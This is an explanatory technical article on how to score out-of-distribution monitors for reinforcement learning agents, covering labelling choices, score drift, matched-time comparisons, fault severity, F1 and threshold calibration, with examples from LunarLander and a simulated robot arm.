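# Scoring out-of-distribution monitors for reinforcement learning agents: F1, the base rate and the alternatives

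## Background: reinforcement learning agents, unfamiliar conditions and runtime monitors

An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor is a program that runs beside a trained reinforcement learning agent and raises an alarm when the agent's situation looks unlike its training conditions. Conditions that match training are called in-distribution (ID). People build OOD monitors because learned controllers are starting to be used in robots, vehicles and industrial plants, where sensors fail and the weather changes, and because these controllers usually give no warning before they go wrong. Researchers often grade a monitor with a single number, F1, which combines the share of unfamiliar moments the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

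### The agent and its task

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more reward. A popular test environment is LunarLander, a small physics simulation in which the agent must land a spacecraft on a pad. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, the state is a list of eight numbers: the craft's two coordinates, its two velocities, its tilt and rate of turn, and two flags that show whether each leg is touching the ground. At every time step the agent picks one of four actions: fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing.

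A transition is the move from one state to the next through an action, and the policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. An episode is one attempt. It starts with the craft at the top of the screen under a random push and ends when the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest, or after 1,000 steps, whichever comes first. On the last step, coming to rest adds 100 points and crashing subtracts 100. A total of 200 or more counts as a solution.

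For *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for monitors, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a LunarLander policy for 210,000 steps and then froze it. The frozen policy scored about 230 points on average. It is a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the total future reward for each of the four actions and takes the action with the highest estimate.

### Why a trained policy keeps acting

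The network returns four value estimates for any input, even a state from a world with weaker gravity or eight numbers of noise, and the policy takes the action with the largest estimate. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, describe learned policies in this position as prone to unpredictable outputs "without signalizing any uncertainty about the current inputs".

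Unfamiliar conditions can lower an agent's reward. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, let a trained LunarLander policy run normally until a random moment and then changed the conditions. The policy averaged 213.5 points with no change, 185.8 with random noise on some of its sensors, 100.5 with altered gravity and 81.0 with altered engine power. They kept the changes mild because a crash is trivial to detect and a monitor is meant to give warning before one. The size of the drop depends on the policy and the setting. When Haider and colleagues ran the sensor-noise scenario with their own policy, the average fell to −129.4, and they reported that they could not reproduce the original results.

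The agent's own actions also shape the data that a monitor has to judge. The action at time $t$ helps to determine the state at $t+1$, so one odd event can affect everything after it, whereas an image classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. One of the faults in *OOD-RL-Bench* is a stuck actuator, where the policy commands one engine and the simulator repeats an earlier action instead. The log holds only the commanded action, as it might on a real machine. The monitor therefore receives a series of reasonable commands followed by motion that does not fit them, and soon by states that the policy would never have reached on its own.

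The loop can also hide a fault. Haider and colleagues applied a disturbance that was severe by their standard to a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. The policy corrected for it so well that it lost only 2% of its reward and the states stayed ordinary throughout.

### Kinds of unfamiliar condition

The literature distinguishes faults that affect only what the agent observes from changes in how the world responds. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind sensory anomalies and the second kind semantic anomalies. Semantic anomalies change the transition function, for example through different gravity. Real sensor faults are often persistent. A smudge on a robot's camera produces the same systematic error in every frame, whereas many benchmarks inject fresh random noise at each step. Nasvytis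 and colleagues found that leading detectors of the time missed persistent errors.

Sensor faults and changes in the dynamics are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Haider and colleagues count tampering with an action before it takes effect as a change in the dynamics, although the physics is unchanged. A sensor fault also alters the trajectory once the policy acts on the bad reading. In an experiment, whether this happens depends on how the fault is introduced. Danesh and Fern corrupt the readings before the policy receives them. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues write five of their nine faults into the recording of a finished, fault-free episode, so the data don't show how the agent would have reacted. Judging an evaluation therefore requires knowing which procedure it used.

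A second division, independent of the first, is by the source of the unfamiliarity. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) separates state-based from environment-based OOD execution. A LunarLander craft falling at very high speed is in a state-based condition. The physics is unchanged, but a good policy almost never reaches that state, so training included little experience of it. A craft under altered gravity is in an environment-based condition. Its states may look familiar, but the same action now has a different result. LunarLander is convenient for such experiments partly because Gymnasium exposes gravity, wind and turbulence as settings, so an experimenter can train under one set of values and test under another. Safety engineers make a similar distinction. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety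 Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) treat a rare traffic sign with few training images as a gap inside the domain that a car's designers meant to cover, and a Chinese sign in front of a car developed for Europe as outside that domain.

The type of unfamiliar condition matters for evaluation because a monitor can detect one type well and another little better than guessing. On LunarLander, Prashant and colleagues tested a monitor based on the agent's uncertainty about future reward. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-distribution sample scores higher than a random in-distribution sample, which is 0.5 for guessing. The monitor's AUROC was 0.850 on rarely visited states and 0.583 when they changed gravity, wind or turbulence.

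### The monitor's loop

Before deployment, someone records the agent in its normal environment, fits the monitor to part of the recording and uses the rest to choose a threshold. During deployment the monitor computes a score at each step, a number meant to be low when things are normal and high when they are not. If the score passes the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots that act on camera images and language instructions, gives the general form. With $s(\tau_t)$ as the score of the trajectory up to time $t$ and $\delta$ as the threshold, the detection time is

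$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\},$$

the first step at which the score exceeds the threshold, or infinity if it never does. The target in that paper is a robot that will fail its task, which is not quite the same thing as an unfamiliar situation, but the loop is identical.

An alarm has no effect unless it triggers a response, such as handing control to a human operator, pulling a car over or switching to a simpler controller that engineers trust. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) states that runtime assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, as well as an alarm.

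### What the score measures

**Distance or density.** The simplest monitors measure how far the current state lies from the training states. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the Mahalanobis distance to flag random, adversarial and OOD states. It takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the normal data and scores a state $x$ as $(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$. Kernel density estimation instead scores a state by how sparse the training data are around it. Both kinds of score can be high for states that are rare but normal. In two of Haider and colleagues' tasks, the robot moves briefly into a stable position and then stays there, and density scores peaked during that harmless initial movement.

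**Value uncertainty.** *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) gave the agent's value network ten output heads, each estimating future reward, and used the variance among the ten estimates as the out-of-distribution score. Training brings the estimates into agreement on familiar state-action pairs, but they still differ on unfamiliar ones. A variant that needs less computation switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much the output changes, but it did not reliably separate familiar from unfamiliar conditions.

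**Prediction error.** A learned dynamics model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state; the monitor then compares the prediction with what happened. The best-known example is PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model of Haider and colleagues. It consists of five neural networks, each fitted to a different resample of the normal transitions, and each outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate of the next state. The monitor draws 200 guesses from each network, 1,000 in all, waits for the actual next state, and takes the smallest error as the score:

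$$\text{score}_t = \min_{m \le 5,\; k \le 200} \frac{1}{d}\left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \right\rVert^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the state. The minimum looks lenient, but one good guess out of a thousand is enough to show that the transition was an ordinary one, and in their tests it beat the mean, the median and the maximum. Since the score takes the action into account, it also catches faults that the policy has managed to correct. On the severely disturbed pole-balancing task PEDM reached an AUROC of 0.96, while the monitors that ignored the action ended up between 0.39 and 0.55.

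Monitors based on **time-series features** summarise a stretch of recent observations instead of a single step. DEXTER, from Nasvytis and colleagues, computes a large set of statistics for each coordinate, such as the number of peaks, the median and the correlation with earlier values. It passes them to isolation forests, which flag points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest of the data. Fewer statistics may be enough, since *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat heavier detectors using an episode's mean and one measure of similarity to the training data, with roughly a six-hundredth of the computation.

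None of the four is best for every fault. Mittag and colleagues ran eight detectors against the nine faults in *OOD-RL-Bench*, comparing each score with one from a fault-free episode at the same time step. Time-series features did best on noisy, missing and shuffled readings, with AUROC of 0.998 or more. Kernel density did best on the stuck actuator (0.919), and PEDM did best when the craft's movements were suddenly too large (0.927). Nearly all the detectors did poorly on delayed observations, because a reading from a few steps ago is still plausible. The best of them, again PEDM, reached only 0.697. These results all come from one policy in one environment.

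In November 2026, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew published a broader comparison, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, which tested fifteen detectors on four faults in six environments, with ten policies in each environment. Their new detector, which combines a forward dynamics model with a backward one, averaged 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. The backward model added no measurable benefit, and they recommend the version without it. Prediction error therefore still looks like the strongest general choice, at least for faults of this sort, but an average over four faults does not reliably predict how well a detector will handle a different one.

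### The four outcomes of an alarm decision

The threshold turns any score into a yes or a no, so each sample has one of four outcomes, with OOD as the positive class. A sample may be a time step, a window of steps or a whole episode. As an invented example, suppose a tester runs a monitor on 1,000 time steps, 100 OOD and 900 ID.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OOD** | 80 (correct alarms) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
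| **ID** | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (correct silences) | 900 |
| **Total** | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Five quantities come straight from the table:

- The **detection rate** $T$ is the share of OOD samples that raise an alarm: 80/100 = 0.80. Other names for it are recall and true-positive rate.
- The **false-alarm rate** $F$, or false-positive rate, is the share of ID samples that raise an alarm: 45/900 = 0.05.
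- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are correct: 80/125 = 0.64.
- The **base rate** $\pi$ is the share of all samples that are OOD: 100/1,000 = 0.10.
- The **class ratio** $r$ is the number of ID samples for each OOD sample: 900/100 = 9, which is the same as $(1-\pi)/\pi$.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate each use a single row of the table, so each describes the monitor's behaviour on one class. Precision uses the alarm column, which counts alarms from both classes, so it also depends on how many samples of each class the tester chose to include.

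## Deciding which samples count as in-distribution and out-of-distribution

The tester must label every test sample as ID or OOD before counting a monitor's correct alarms and misses. For an image classifier, the classes can make this easy, since a photograph of a frog is OOD for a network that sorts cats from dogs. Reinforcement learning data have no such classes, as Nasvytis and colleagues point out, so the tester has to choose a rule. The tester also decides what counts as one sample, which ID samples to compare against and how strong to make each fault. Any of these decisions can change the score of the same monitor.

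### Unfamiliar or unsafe

Most evaluations label samples by what the experimenter did. Nasvytis and colleagues define a step as OOD if it has a sensory fault or changed dynamics, and as ID otherwise. This rule is easy to apply because the experimenter knows when the fault began, but the labels don't depend on whether the agent was in trouble. Rare states also count as ID if there is no fault or change in dynamics, so an alarm for a lander falling unusually fast would be scored as a false alarm.

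In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) set out several other definitions of an unknown event. The strictest treats everything absent from training as unknown. This permits firm guarantees about the agent's behaviour, but it allows no generalisation, and a monitor built on it would raise alarms almost constantly. Looser definitions count a situation as known if it resembles training in its single states, whole trajectories, the process that generates the transitions, background parameters such as friction, the meaning of the scene, the expected reward, or the task. These definitions don't always agree. For example, a robot arm that throws boxes visits quite different states from one that picks them up, although the environment is the same.

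Their experiments tested the effect of this choice using a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a goal. The trained policy succeeded in 99 of 100 undisturbed episodes. They froze it and recorded 100 episodes under each of five disturbances: a box twice as large in each dimension, a box 20 times as heavy, a sphere in place of the box, a box that starts near the edge of the table, and a box that slides along at constant speed. On a strict reading of the definition from Nasvytis and colleagues, the box near the edge would not be an anomaly, because only its starting position changes. An episode was safety-critical if the box fell to the floor, or fell onto the table from more than 10 cm.

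The study compared three monitors. One measures the distance from the current state to the training states, one uses a recurrent network's error in predicting the next several states, and the third, PEDM, uses an ensemble of dynamics models. The study first labelled every step of the undisturbed episodes in-distribution and every step of the disturbed episodes out-of-distribution. With these labels, the monitors performed nearly the same on average, with AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90.

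Then they checked whether the alarm came in time to prevent the accident. They replayed each accident episode from the same initial conditions, stopping the arm one step earlier each time, until stopping it prevented the accident. An alarm before that step counted as correct, and a later alarm or none at all counted as a miss.

| Disturbance | Successful episodes | Critical episodes | Preventable by stopping | AUROC for disturbance (distance / recurrent / PEDM) | Share of accidents flagged in time (same order) |
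|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 14 | 52 | 51 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.94 / 0.98 |
| Heavier box | 82 | 30 | 30 | 0.76 / 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.10 / 0.13 / 0.43 |
| Sphere | 56 | 36 | 32 | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.58 / 0.69 / 0.81 |
| Box near edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 0.83 / 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.92 / 0.67 / 0.75 |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.32 / 0.29 |

The monitors no longer tie when they are scored on detecting accidents in time. PEDM flagged 65% of accidents in time on average, compared with 55% for the recurrent network and 52% for the distance monitor. The distance monitor came last here, but under the disturbance labels it had narrowly led on average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds.

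The false-alarm rates averaged between 0.81 and 0.85, mostly because of the labels. The published rates match those obtained by counting any alarm during an accident-free episode as false. Each monitor raised an alarm in at least 47 of the 48 accident-free episodes with the larger box. The box was always twice its normal size in these episodes, so the alarms were correct under the first set of labels.

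The two evaluations differ in more than their labels, so comparisons between them need some caution. The AUROCs treat each time step as a sample and need no threshold, while the timely-detection rates treat each episode as a sample and use a fixed threshold. The timely-detection labels also depend on the fallback, which was to stop the arm. Stopping it could have prevented only 27 of the 68 moving-box accidents, but the published rates appear to divide by all 68, which would cap any monitor's score on that row at 0.40. A better fallback would have changed the labels and raised the maximum score.

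Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that testers should drop the OOD label altogether and judge a monitor on whether it catches the model's errors. Their work concerns image classifiers. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the right one, they define the network's scope as

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

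and the ideal monitor rejects everything outside it. On this view, distance from the training data is only a proxy for error, and a badly defined one. When they brightened a set of test images in three stages, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. It is not obvious at which stage the images became OOD, but it is perfectly clear which answers were wrong.

They also measured how well OOD labels serve as a proxy for network errors. Using the true ID and OOD labels, they simulated a flawless OOD monitor and counted how many errors it caught, across 27 OOD datasets and two networks. In the 18 cases where the OOD images belonged to new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 0.93, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images and the monitor let those through. With altered or adversarial images, the monitor missed more errors and also rejected many correct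 answers. Six real monitors also compared differently when scored on errors than when scored on OOD labels. Outside-the-Box was clearly the best at catching errors, but the OOD labels did not show this advantage.

In the robot-arm data, a flawless OOD monitor would raise an alarm in all 500 disturbed episodes. It would catch all 198 accidents if its alarms came early enough, but it would also interrupt 302 episodes that had no accident.

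A related criticism concerns the monitors' scores rather than the OOD labels. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier's uncertainty about which label to assign differs from the probability that the input comes from another distribution. A classifier can be uncertain about a blurry image of a cat, even if it was trained on cats, and confident about an unknown object. The researchers also found that distance scores can fail. With a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, one such score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The mismatch between uncertainty and OOD status could also affect reinforcement learning, where a monitor that measures value uncertainty might do poorly on OOD labels but still be useful for finding states where the agent's estimates are unreliable.

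The case for error labels is strongest where errors are easy to identify. Guérin and colleagues say that error labels are easy to compute, which is true for labelled images. But for an agent's actions, Haider and colleagues note that there is usually no ground truth for the right action in a given state, and whether an action was a mistake may depend on everything that follows. A tester can label whole episodes as failures instead, but this requires a supply of failed episodes. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes an earlier robotics project that had to collect about 2,000 trajectories, roughly two hours of running the robot, to train a failure classifier. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) similarly notes that calibrating a failure detector to provide guarantees would require both successful and unsuccessful runs.

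Timing is another reason to use the unfamiliarity label. In the robot-arm experiments, the fallback had to take over an average of 10 to 20 steps before the accident, depending on the disturbance. If the label turned positive only when something went wrong, alarms that came too late would be scored as correct. The unfamiliarity label is positive from the start because the disturbance is already present. Haider and colleagues solved the timing problem by replaying episodes to build their labels, but this requires a simulator that can reproduce an episode exactly.

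A monitor can also combine the two ideas. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only if the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's actions are unusually uncertain. It predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one of the two signs. Many robots succeed in unfamiliar conditions, and also requiring uncertain actions reduces false alarms when they do.

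On balance, OOD labels are a reasonable default for reinforcement learning because the experimenter controls the fault and knows when it starts. However, the resulting detection rate doesn't measure the share of accidents prevented. Reporting the agent's failure rate under each fault helps readers see how much the two differ. If the simulator allows replays, it is worth also scoring the monitor against labels based on whether the agent fails.

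### Time steps, windows and episodes

Suppose an episode has 500 steps, numbered 0 to 499, and a fault begins at step 166. The monitor raises a false alarm on steps 120 to 124, stays silent until step 226, then raises an alarm on every step to the end. The table counts this record in several ways. A window counts as an alarm if the monitor raises one on any step inside it. The window covering steps 150 to 199 contains the start of the fault, so the tester has to decide how to treat it.

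| Unit of scoring | Correct alarms | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 274 | 60 | 5 | 161 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 50-step window, mixed window counts as OOD | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 50-step window, mixed window left out | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Whole episode | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | undefined |

The false-alarm rate is 3% by step and 33% by window, because the five false alarms are a small share of the 166 ID steps but fall in one of only three ID windows. The whole-episode row has no ID samples, so scoring by episode requires adding episodes with no fault. That row would also look the same if the monitor had raised only the early alarm on steps 120 to 124 and missed the fault. A sensible episode rule therefore counts only alarms after the fault's onset as correct.

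A small false-alarm rate per step can become a large one per episode. If steps were independent, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per step would raise at least one false alarm in 99% of clean 500-step episodes ($1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$). Real scores tend to stay high or low for several steps in a row, which lowers the per-episode rate, but it is still very different from the per-step rate. The per-episode rate is the relevant one for an operator who stops the machine at the first alarm.

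Step labels also cause problems around the onset of a fault. Many monitors, including the detector from Aljaafari and colleagues, compute each score from a window of recent readings. If a fault starts at step 166 and the window is 20 steps long, the score at step 166 uses 19 normal readings and one faulty one, and the window doesn't contain only faulty readings until step 185. A tester who labels each window by its latest step will count any step from 166 to 184 without an alarm as a miss.

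Some steps labelled OOD may also contain nothing unusual for a monitor to detect. The robot arm's observations include positions and movements but not weight, so a heavy box looks normal until the arm touches it. Haider and colleagues count all steps with the heavy box as OOD, which probably explains part of why all three monitors had a low AUROC on that test. Two of the faults in *OOD-RL-Bench* raise the same problem. One alters the lander's motion only on steps when the policy fires the main engine, and the other starts at zero strength and builds up over 200 steps. Mittag and colleagues label every step from the onset of either fault as OOD, so a detection rate below 1 on these faults is partly due to the labels.

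Finally, a test set can contain many steps but little independent evidence. Twenty episodes like the one above contain 6,680 OOD steps but only 20 onsets, and they may all come from one policy. In their November 2026 study, Mittag and colleagues score individual steps but treat each trained policy as a single observation when they compute confidence intervals. Episodes from one policy share its behavior and the detectors fitted to its data, so counting them as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

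### Where the negatives come from

In the worked example, the ID samples came from the beginning of the same episode as the OOD samples. This keeps the policy, simulator and random seed the same, but the two classes then come from different parts of the episode. That is a problem because many monitors' scores change during an episode even when nothing is wrong, which is called score drift. For example, a lander spends its early steps in free flight and its later ones touching the ground, and learned models tend to make larger errors around contacts and near the end of an episode.

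Drift alone can give a useless monitor a perfect AUROC of 1.0. If the score is just the number of the current time step, every step after the onset scores higher than every step before it, even though the score uses no information about the lander. Moving the onset to a random step doesn't help if the tester still compares the late part of each episode with the early part of the same episode.

*OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026, includes a null test for drift in detectors' scores. The benchmark has nine types of fault, with 20 episodes for each, and every fault begins at step 166 of an episode of at most 500 steps. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 clean runs and scored them on the faulty episodes. For the null test, they took clean runs and labelled everything from step 166 onwards as anomalous. Since these runs contain no anomaly, a detector without drift should get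 an AUROC of about 0.5.

Most detectors scored the early and late parts of clean runs differently. The worst used Lyapunov exponents to measure how quickly the agent's trajectory moves apart from similar stretches of normal data, and it separated the two parts with an AUROC of 0.812. PEDM, the time-series features and three other detectors had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. Kernel density had an AUROC of 0.376, which is below 0.5 because its scores tended to fall as the episode went on, so a before-and-after comparison would make it look worse than it is.

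One possible correction is to subtract the null result:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{adj}} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{raw}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{null}} + 0.5,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Mittag and colleagues offer this only as a diagnostic, and it is easy to see why it would make a poor headline score. A detector with a null AUROC of 0.65 cannot get above 0.85 after the adjustment, even if it ranks every faulty step above every normal one.

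Their main results use a matched-time comparison instead. Each faulty episode has a clean twin with the same random seed, and the ID samples are the twin's scores at the same time steps. If $z$ is the detector's score and $t^*$ the onset, the AUROC is

$$\Pr\left(z^{\text{fault}}_{t} > z^{\text{clean}}_{t'}\right), \qquad t,\, t' \ge t^*,$$

with $t$ and $t'$ picked at random from the steps after the onset. Both classes now cover the same stretch of the episode, so the step-counting monitor drops to 0.5. The classes are also equal in size, whereas the before-and-after labels make 334 of 500 steps OOD, and that difference in base rate matters for F1.

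The two detectors looked close in the before-and-after comparison, where the average AUROC across the nine faults was 0.901 for the Lyapunov detector and 0.935 for PEDM. With matched times, the Lyapunov detector fell to 0.539 and PEDM to 0.874. Nearly all of the Lyapunov detector's apparent skill therefore came from drift, while PEDM kept most of its performance.

For a fault written into a finished recording, the clean twin is the recording before the change. For a fault in the live simulator, it is a second run with the same seed and no fault, and the two runs diverge after the onset as the policy reacts. The score then covers the fault's consequences as well as the fault itself. Testers usually want this, but they can't conclude from the score that a detector has identified the cause. On the stuck actuator, for example, kernel density did well because the craft soon ended up in unusual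 states.

Matching times still leaves three limitations. The formula pools scores from all the steps after the onset, so drift can no longer create a difference between the classes, but it still spreads out the scores within each class and can hide a weak fault. The comparison also leaves out the steps before the onset, so it gives no information about false alarms early in an episode. Finally, it is only possible in testing, because a deployed agent has no matching clean run. The deployed monitor needs a threshold that works despite drift, and the tester has to check the false-alarm rate on complete clean runs.

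The follow-up study of November 2026 shows how easily drift can mislead detector designers. Mittag and colleagues measured how much a detector gains from seeing the agent's actions as well as its states. In a pilot with one policy and before-and-after labels, the gain in AUROC appeared to be 0.09. In the full study, with matched times and ten policies in each of six environments, it was 0.010 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.011), a real effect but about a ninth of the pilot estimate. Because they changed the comparison and the number of policies together, the study can't separate the effect of drift from the effect of relying on one policy.

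They repeated the null test on all fifteen detectors. Eight falsely reported anomalies in clean runs, including PEDM and the paper's own new detector. These results don't quite match what the earlier benchmark suggested. Ensemble disagreement, which scores a transition by how much several models' predictions differ, had shown clear drift on LunarLander in July but passed in November. Drift seems to depend on the environment and the details of the set-up as well as the type of detector, so a tester should rerun the null test for each new evaluation instead of relying on a published list.

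A comparison that removes drift could also remove real detections. To check, Mittag and colleagues took each faulty episode and its clean twin, cut them into 25-step blocks, and randomly swapped the labels "faulty" and "clean" within each block. Repeating this 1,000 times gave the range of AUROCs to expect if the labels were unrelated to the detectors' scores. All fifteen detectors scored significantly above that range on the true labels, so each was detecting a real difference between faulty and clean episodes.

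### Choosing the strength of the fault

Once the labels are settled, the tester still controls how far OOD samples differ from ID ones. In *OOD-RL-Bench* each fault has a severity $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. One fault multiplies every change in the lander's state by $1 + 1.5\sigma$. On that fault, PEDM's matched-time AUROC rises from 0.608 at a severity of 0.1 to 0.826 at 0.4 and 0.927 at 0.8. A researcher who tries several severities and picks one can make the same detector look mediocre or excellent. If two detectors respond differently to severity, the choice can also determine which scores higher.

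For the November study, Mittag and colleagues therefore fixed the severities before they ran any detector. Using a pilot policy and 20 random seeds, they tried a range of severities for each fault in each environment and measured the effect directly from the recordings. For some faults, the effect was the average difference between the faulty states and the clean twin's states; for a stuck actuator, it was how far the executed actions departed from the commanded ones. They then fitted a curve that could only stay level or rise with severity, and used it to choose five levels at roughly 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the largest effect the fault could produce.

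The procedure also rejected faults that the experimenters could not control properly. A fault failed if its effect clearly shrank as the severity setting went up, if it had fewer than five distinct levels of effect, or if the simulation became unstable. Faults that depend on a particular action failed if that action was too rare or too common. Of 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 passed. Only four faults passed in all six environments: noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck actuator. The study's main averages use only these four. The original plan required at least six faults per environment. Mittag and colleagues lowered this to four after seeing which combinations had passed, but before any detector had produced a score.

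This removes one way of favouring a detector, but it also leaves the hardest known cases out of the main averages. Delayed observations and the fault tied to a particular action were the two hardest to detect on LunarLander in July, and each failed the check in four of the six environments. Three of the four remaining faults are changes to a finished recording, so the policy never had a chance to react to them. The five levels are also not comparable between faults, because forty per cent of the largest possible effect may be a slight disturbance for one fault and a serious one for another. The pilot policy that set the levels may also have reacted differently from the ten policies in the main study.

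## Setting the alarm threshold and computing F1

F1 is calculated from the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, so a tester must first choose a threshold that turns each of the monitor's raw scores into an alarm or a silence. This choice can matter as much as the monitor. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents that write software, gives results for one score at two thresholds. At a threshold of 0.957, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of the failures, which gives an F1 of 0.20. At 0.750, it caught 85.2% of the failures and 86.4% of its alarms were correct, which gives an F1 of 0.86.

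### Thresholds from normal data

Nobody knows before deployment what the unfamiliar conditions will look like, so most threshold rules use only a monitor's scores under normal conditions. These rules differ in how well they control the false-alarm rate.

Sedlmeier and colleagues, whose monitor measures the agent's uncertainty about future reward, take the mean uncertainty on the training data and add one standard deviation:

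$$c = \bar{U} + \sigma(U).$$

They describe this as a first solution. It adjusts as training goes on, which is an advantage, but its false-alarm rate depends on the shape of the distribution. If the uncertainties were normally distributed, about 16% of ID samples would exceed the threshold. For other distributions, the share could be anything from almost nothing to 50%. Even 16% is a lot for a monitor that checks every step, since it means about 80 false alarms in a clean 500-step episode. The true rate may be higher still, because a network's uncertainty is usually lowest on the samples it trained on, and the threshold is computed from those samples.

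Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derive their threshold from the chi-squared distribution. Their monitor takes the last hidden layer of the agent's network, compresses it to 50 features, and fits a mean and covariance for each action. It scores a state by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest mean. If the features for each action are Gaussian, the squared distance from the correct mean follows a chi-squared distribution with 50 degrees of freedom, so it exceeds 67.5 only 5% of the time. The nearest mean is never farther away than the correct one, so a threshold of 67.5 should give a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

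The published accuracies give a rough check on the false-alarm rate, because the test sets had equal numbers of normal and abnormal states. On the Atari game Enduro, a robust version of the monitor scored 95.9% on five of the six kinds of abnormal state. The identical scores suggest that it caught essentially every abnormal state and that its errors were false alarms, at a rate of about 8%. On the game FishingDerby, the same version scored 99.3%, so its false-alarm rate there was at most 1.4%. The nominal 5% was only a rough guide to the actual rate, probably because the features aren't really Gaussian.

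Setting the threshold at a percentile of the clean scores avoids assumptions about the shape of their distribution. Mittag and colleagues use a high percentile for most of the detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*. With the 99th percentile, 1% of the clean steps used for calibration exceed the threshold, and new clean steps should exceed it at about the same rate if they resemble the calibration steps. If scores tend to drift upward during an episode, a single threshold gives fewer false alarms than intended early on and more later.

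In their November 2026 study, Mittag and colleagues deal with drift by standardising the score separately at each time step. If $i_t$ is the raw score, and $\mu(t)$ and $\sigma(t)$ are the mean and standard deviation of clean scores at step $t$, the new score is

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}.$$

A value of 3 then means roughly the same at step 10 as at step 400, so one threshold can serve the whole episode. At medium fault severity, this raised the AUROC by 0.009. The threshold was set on clean episodes not used to fit the detector, which is good practice under any of these rules.

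For PEDM, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score on held-out normal transitions. If the samples are interchangeable, a new normal sample exceeds the highest of $n$ earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$, so a larger calibration set tends to give a higher threshold. A single odd transition can set the threshold, so the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets. With 99 samples it averages 1%, but about one set in seven would give a rate above 2%. Using the maximum also tends to delay alarms.

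### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration generalises the percentile and maximum rules and attaches a guarantee to them. The monitor scores $n$ held-out normal samples $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$. For a new sample $X$ it then computes a p-value, as defined by Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(Z_i) \ge s(X)\}}{n+1}.$$

The numerator of the p-value is one plus the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score. The monitor raises an alarm if $p \le u$, where $u$ is the false-alarm rate the user accepts. With 999 calibration samples and $u = 0.01$, it raises an alarm when at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as the new score. For a normal sample, the probability of an alarm is at most $u$, regardless of the score distribution or the quality of the detector. The maximum rule sets $u = 1/(n+1)$, the smallest possible p-value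 with $n$ calibration samples. With 50 calibration samples, the p-value can't fall below 0.0196, so a monitor set to 1% would never raise an alarm.

The guarantee requires the calibration samples and the new sample to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Time steps in an episode don't meet this condition, because neighbouring steps resemble each other and drift makes late steps differ from early ones. A tester can instead treat each episode as one sample and use its highest score. If clean episodes are exchangeable, at most a share $u$ of them will then contain any false alarm. This requires more data, because a limit of 5% needs at least 19 clean episodes and a limit of 1% needs at least 99. *OOD-RL-Bench* fits its detectors to 30 clean runs, and another 30 for calibration would allow a limit as low as about 3.2%.

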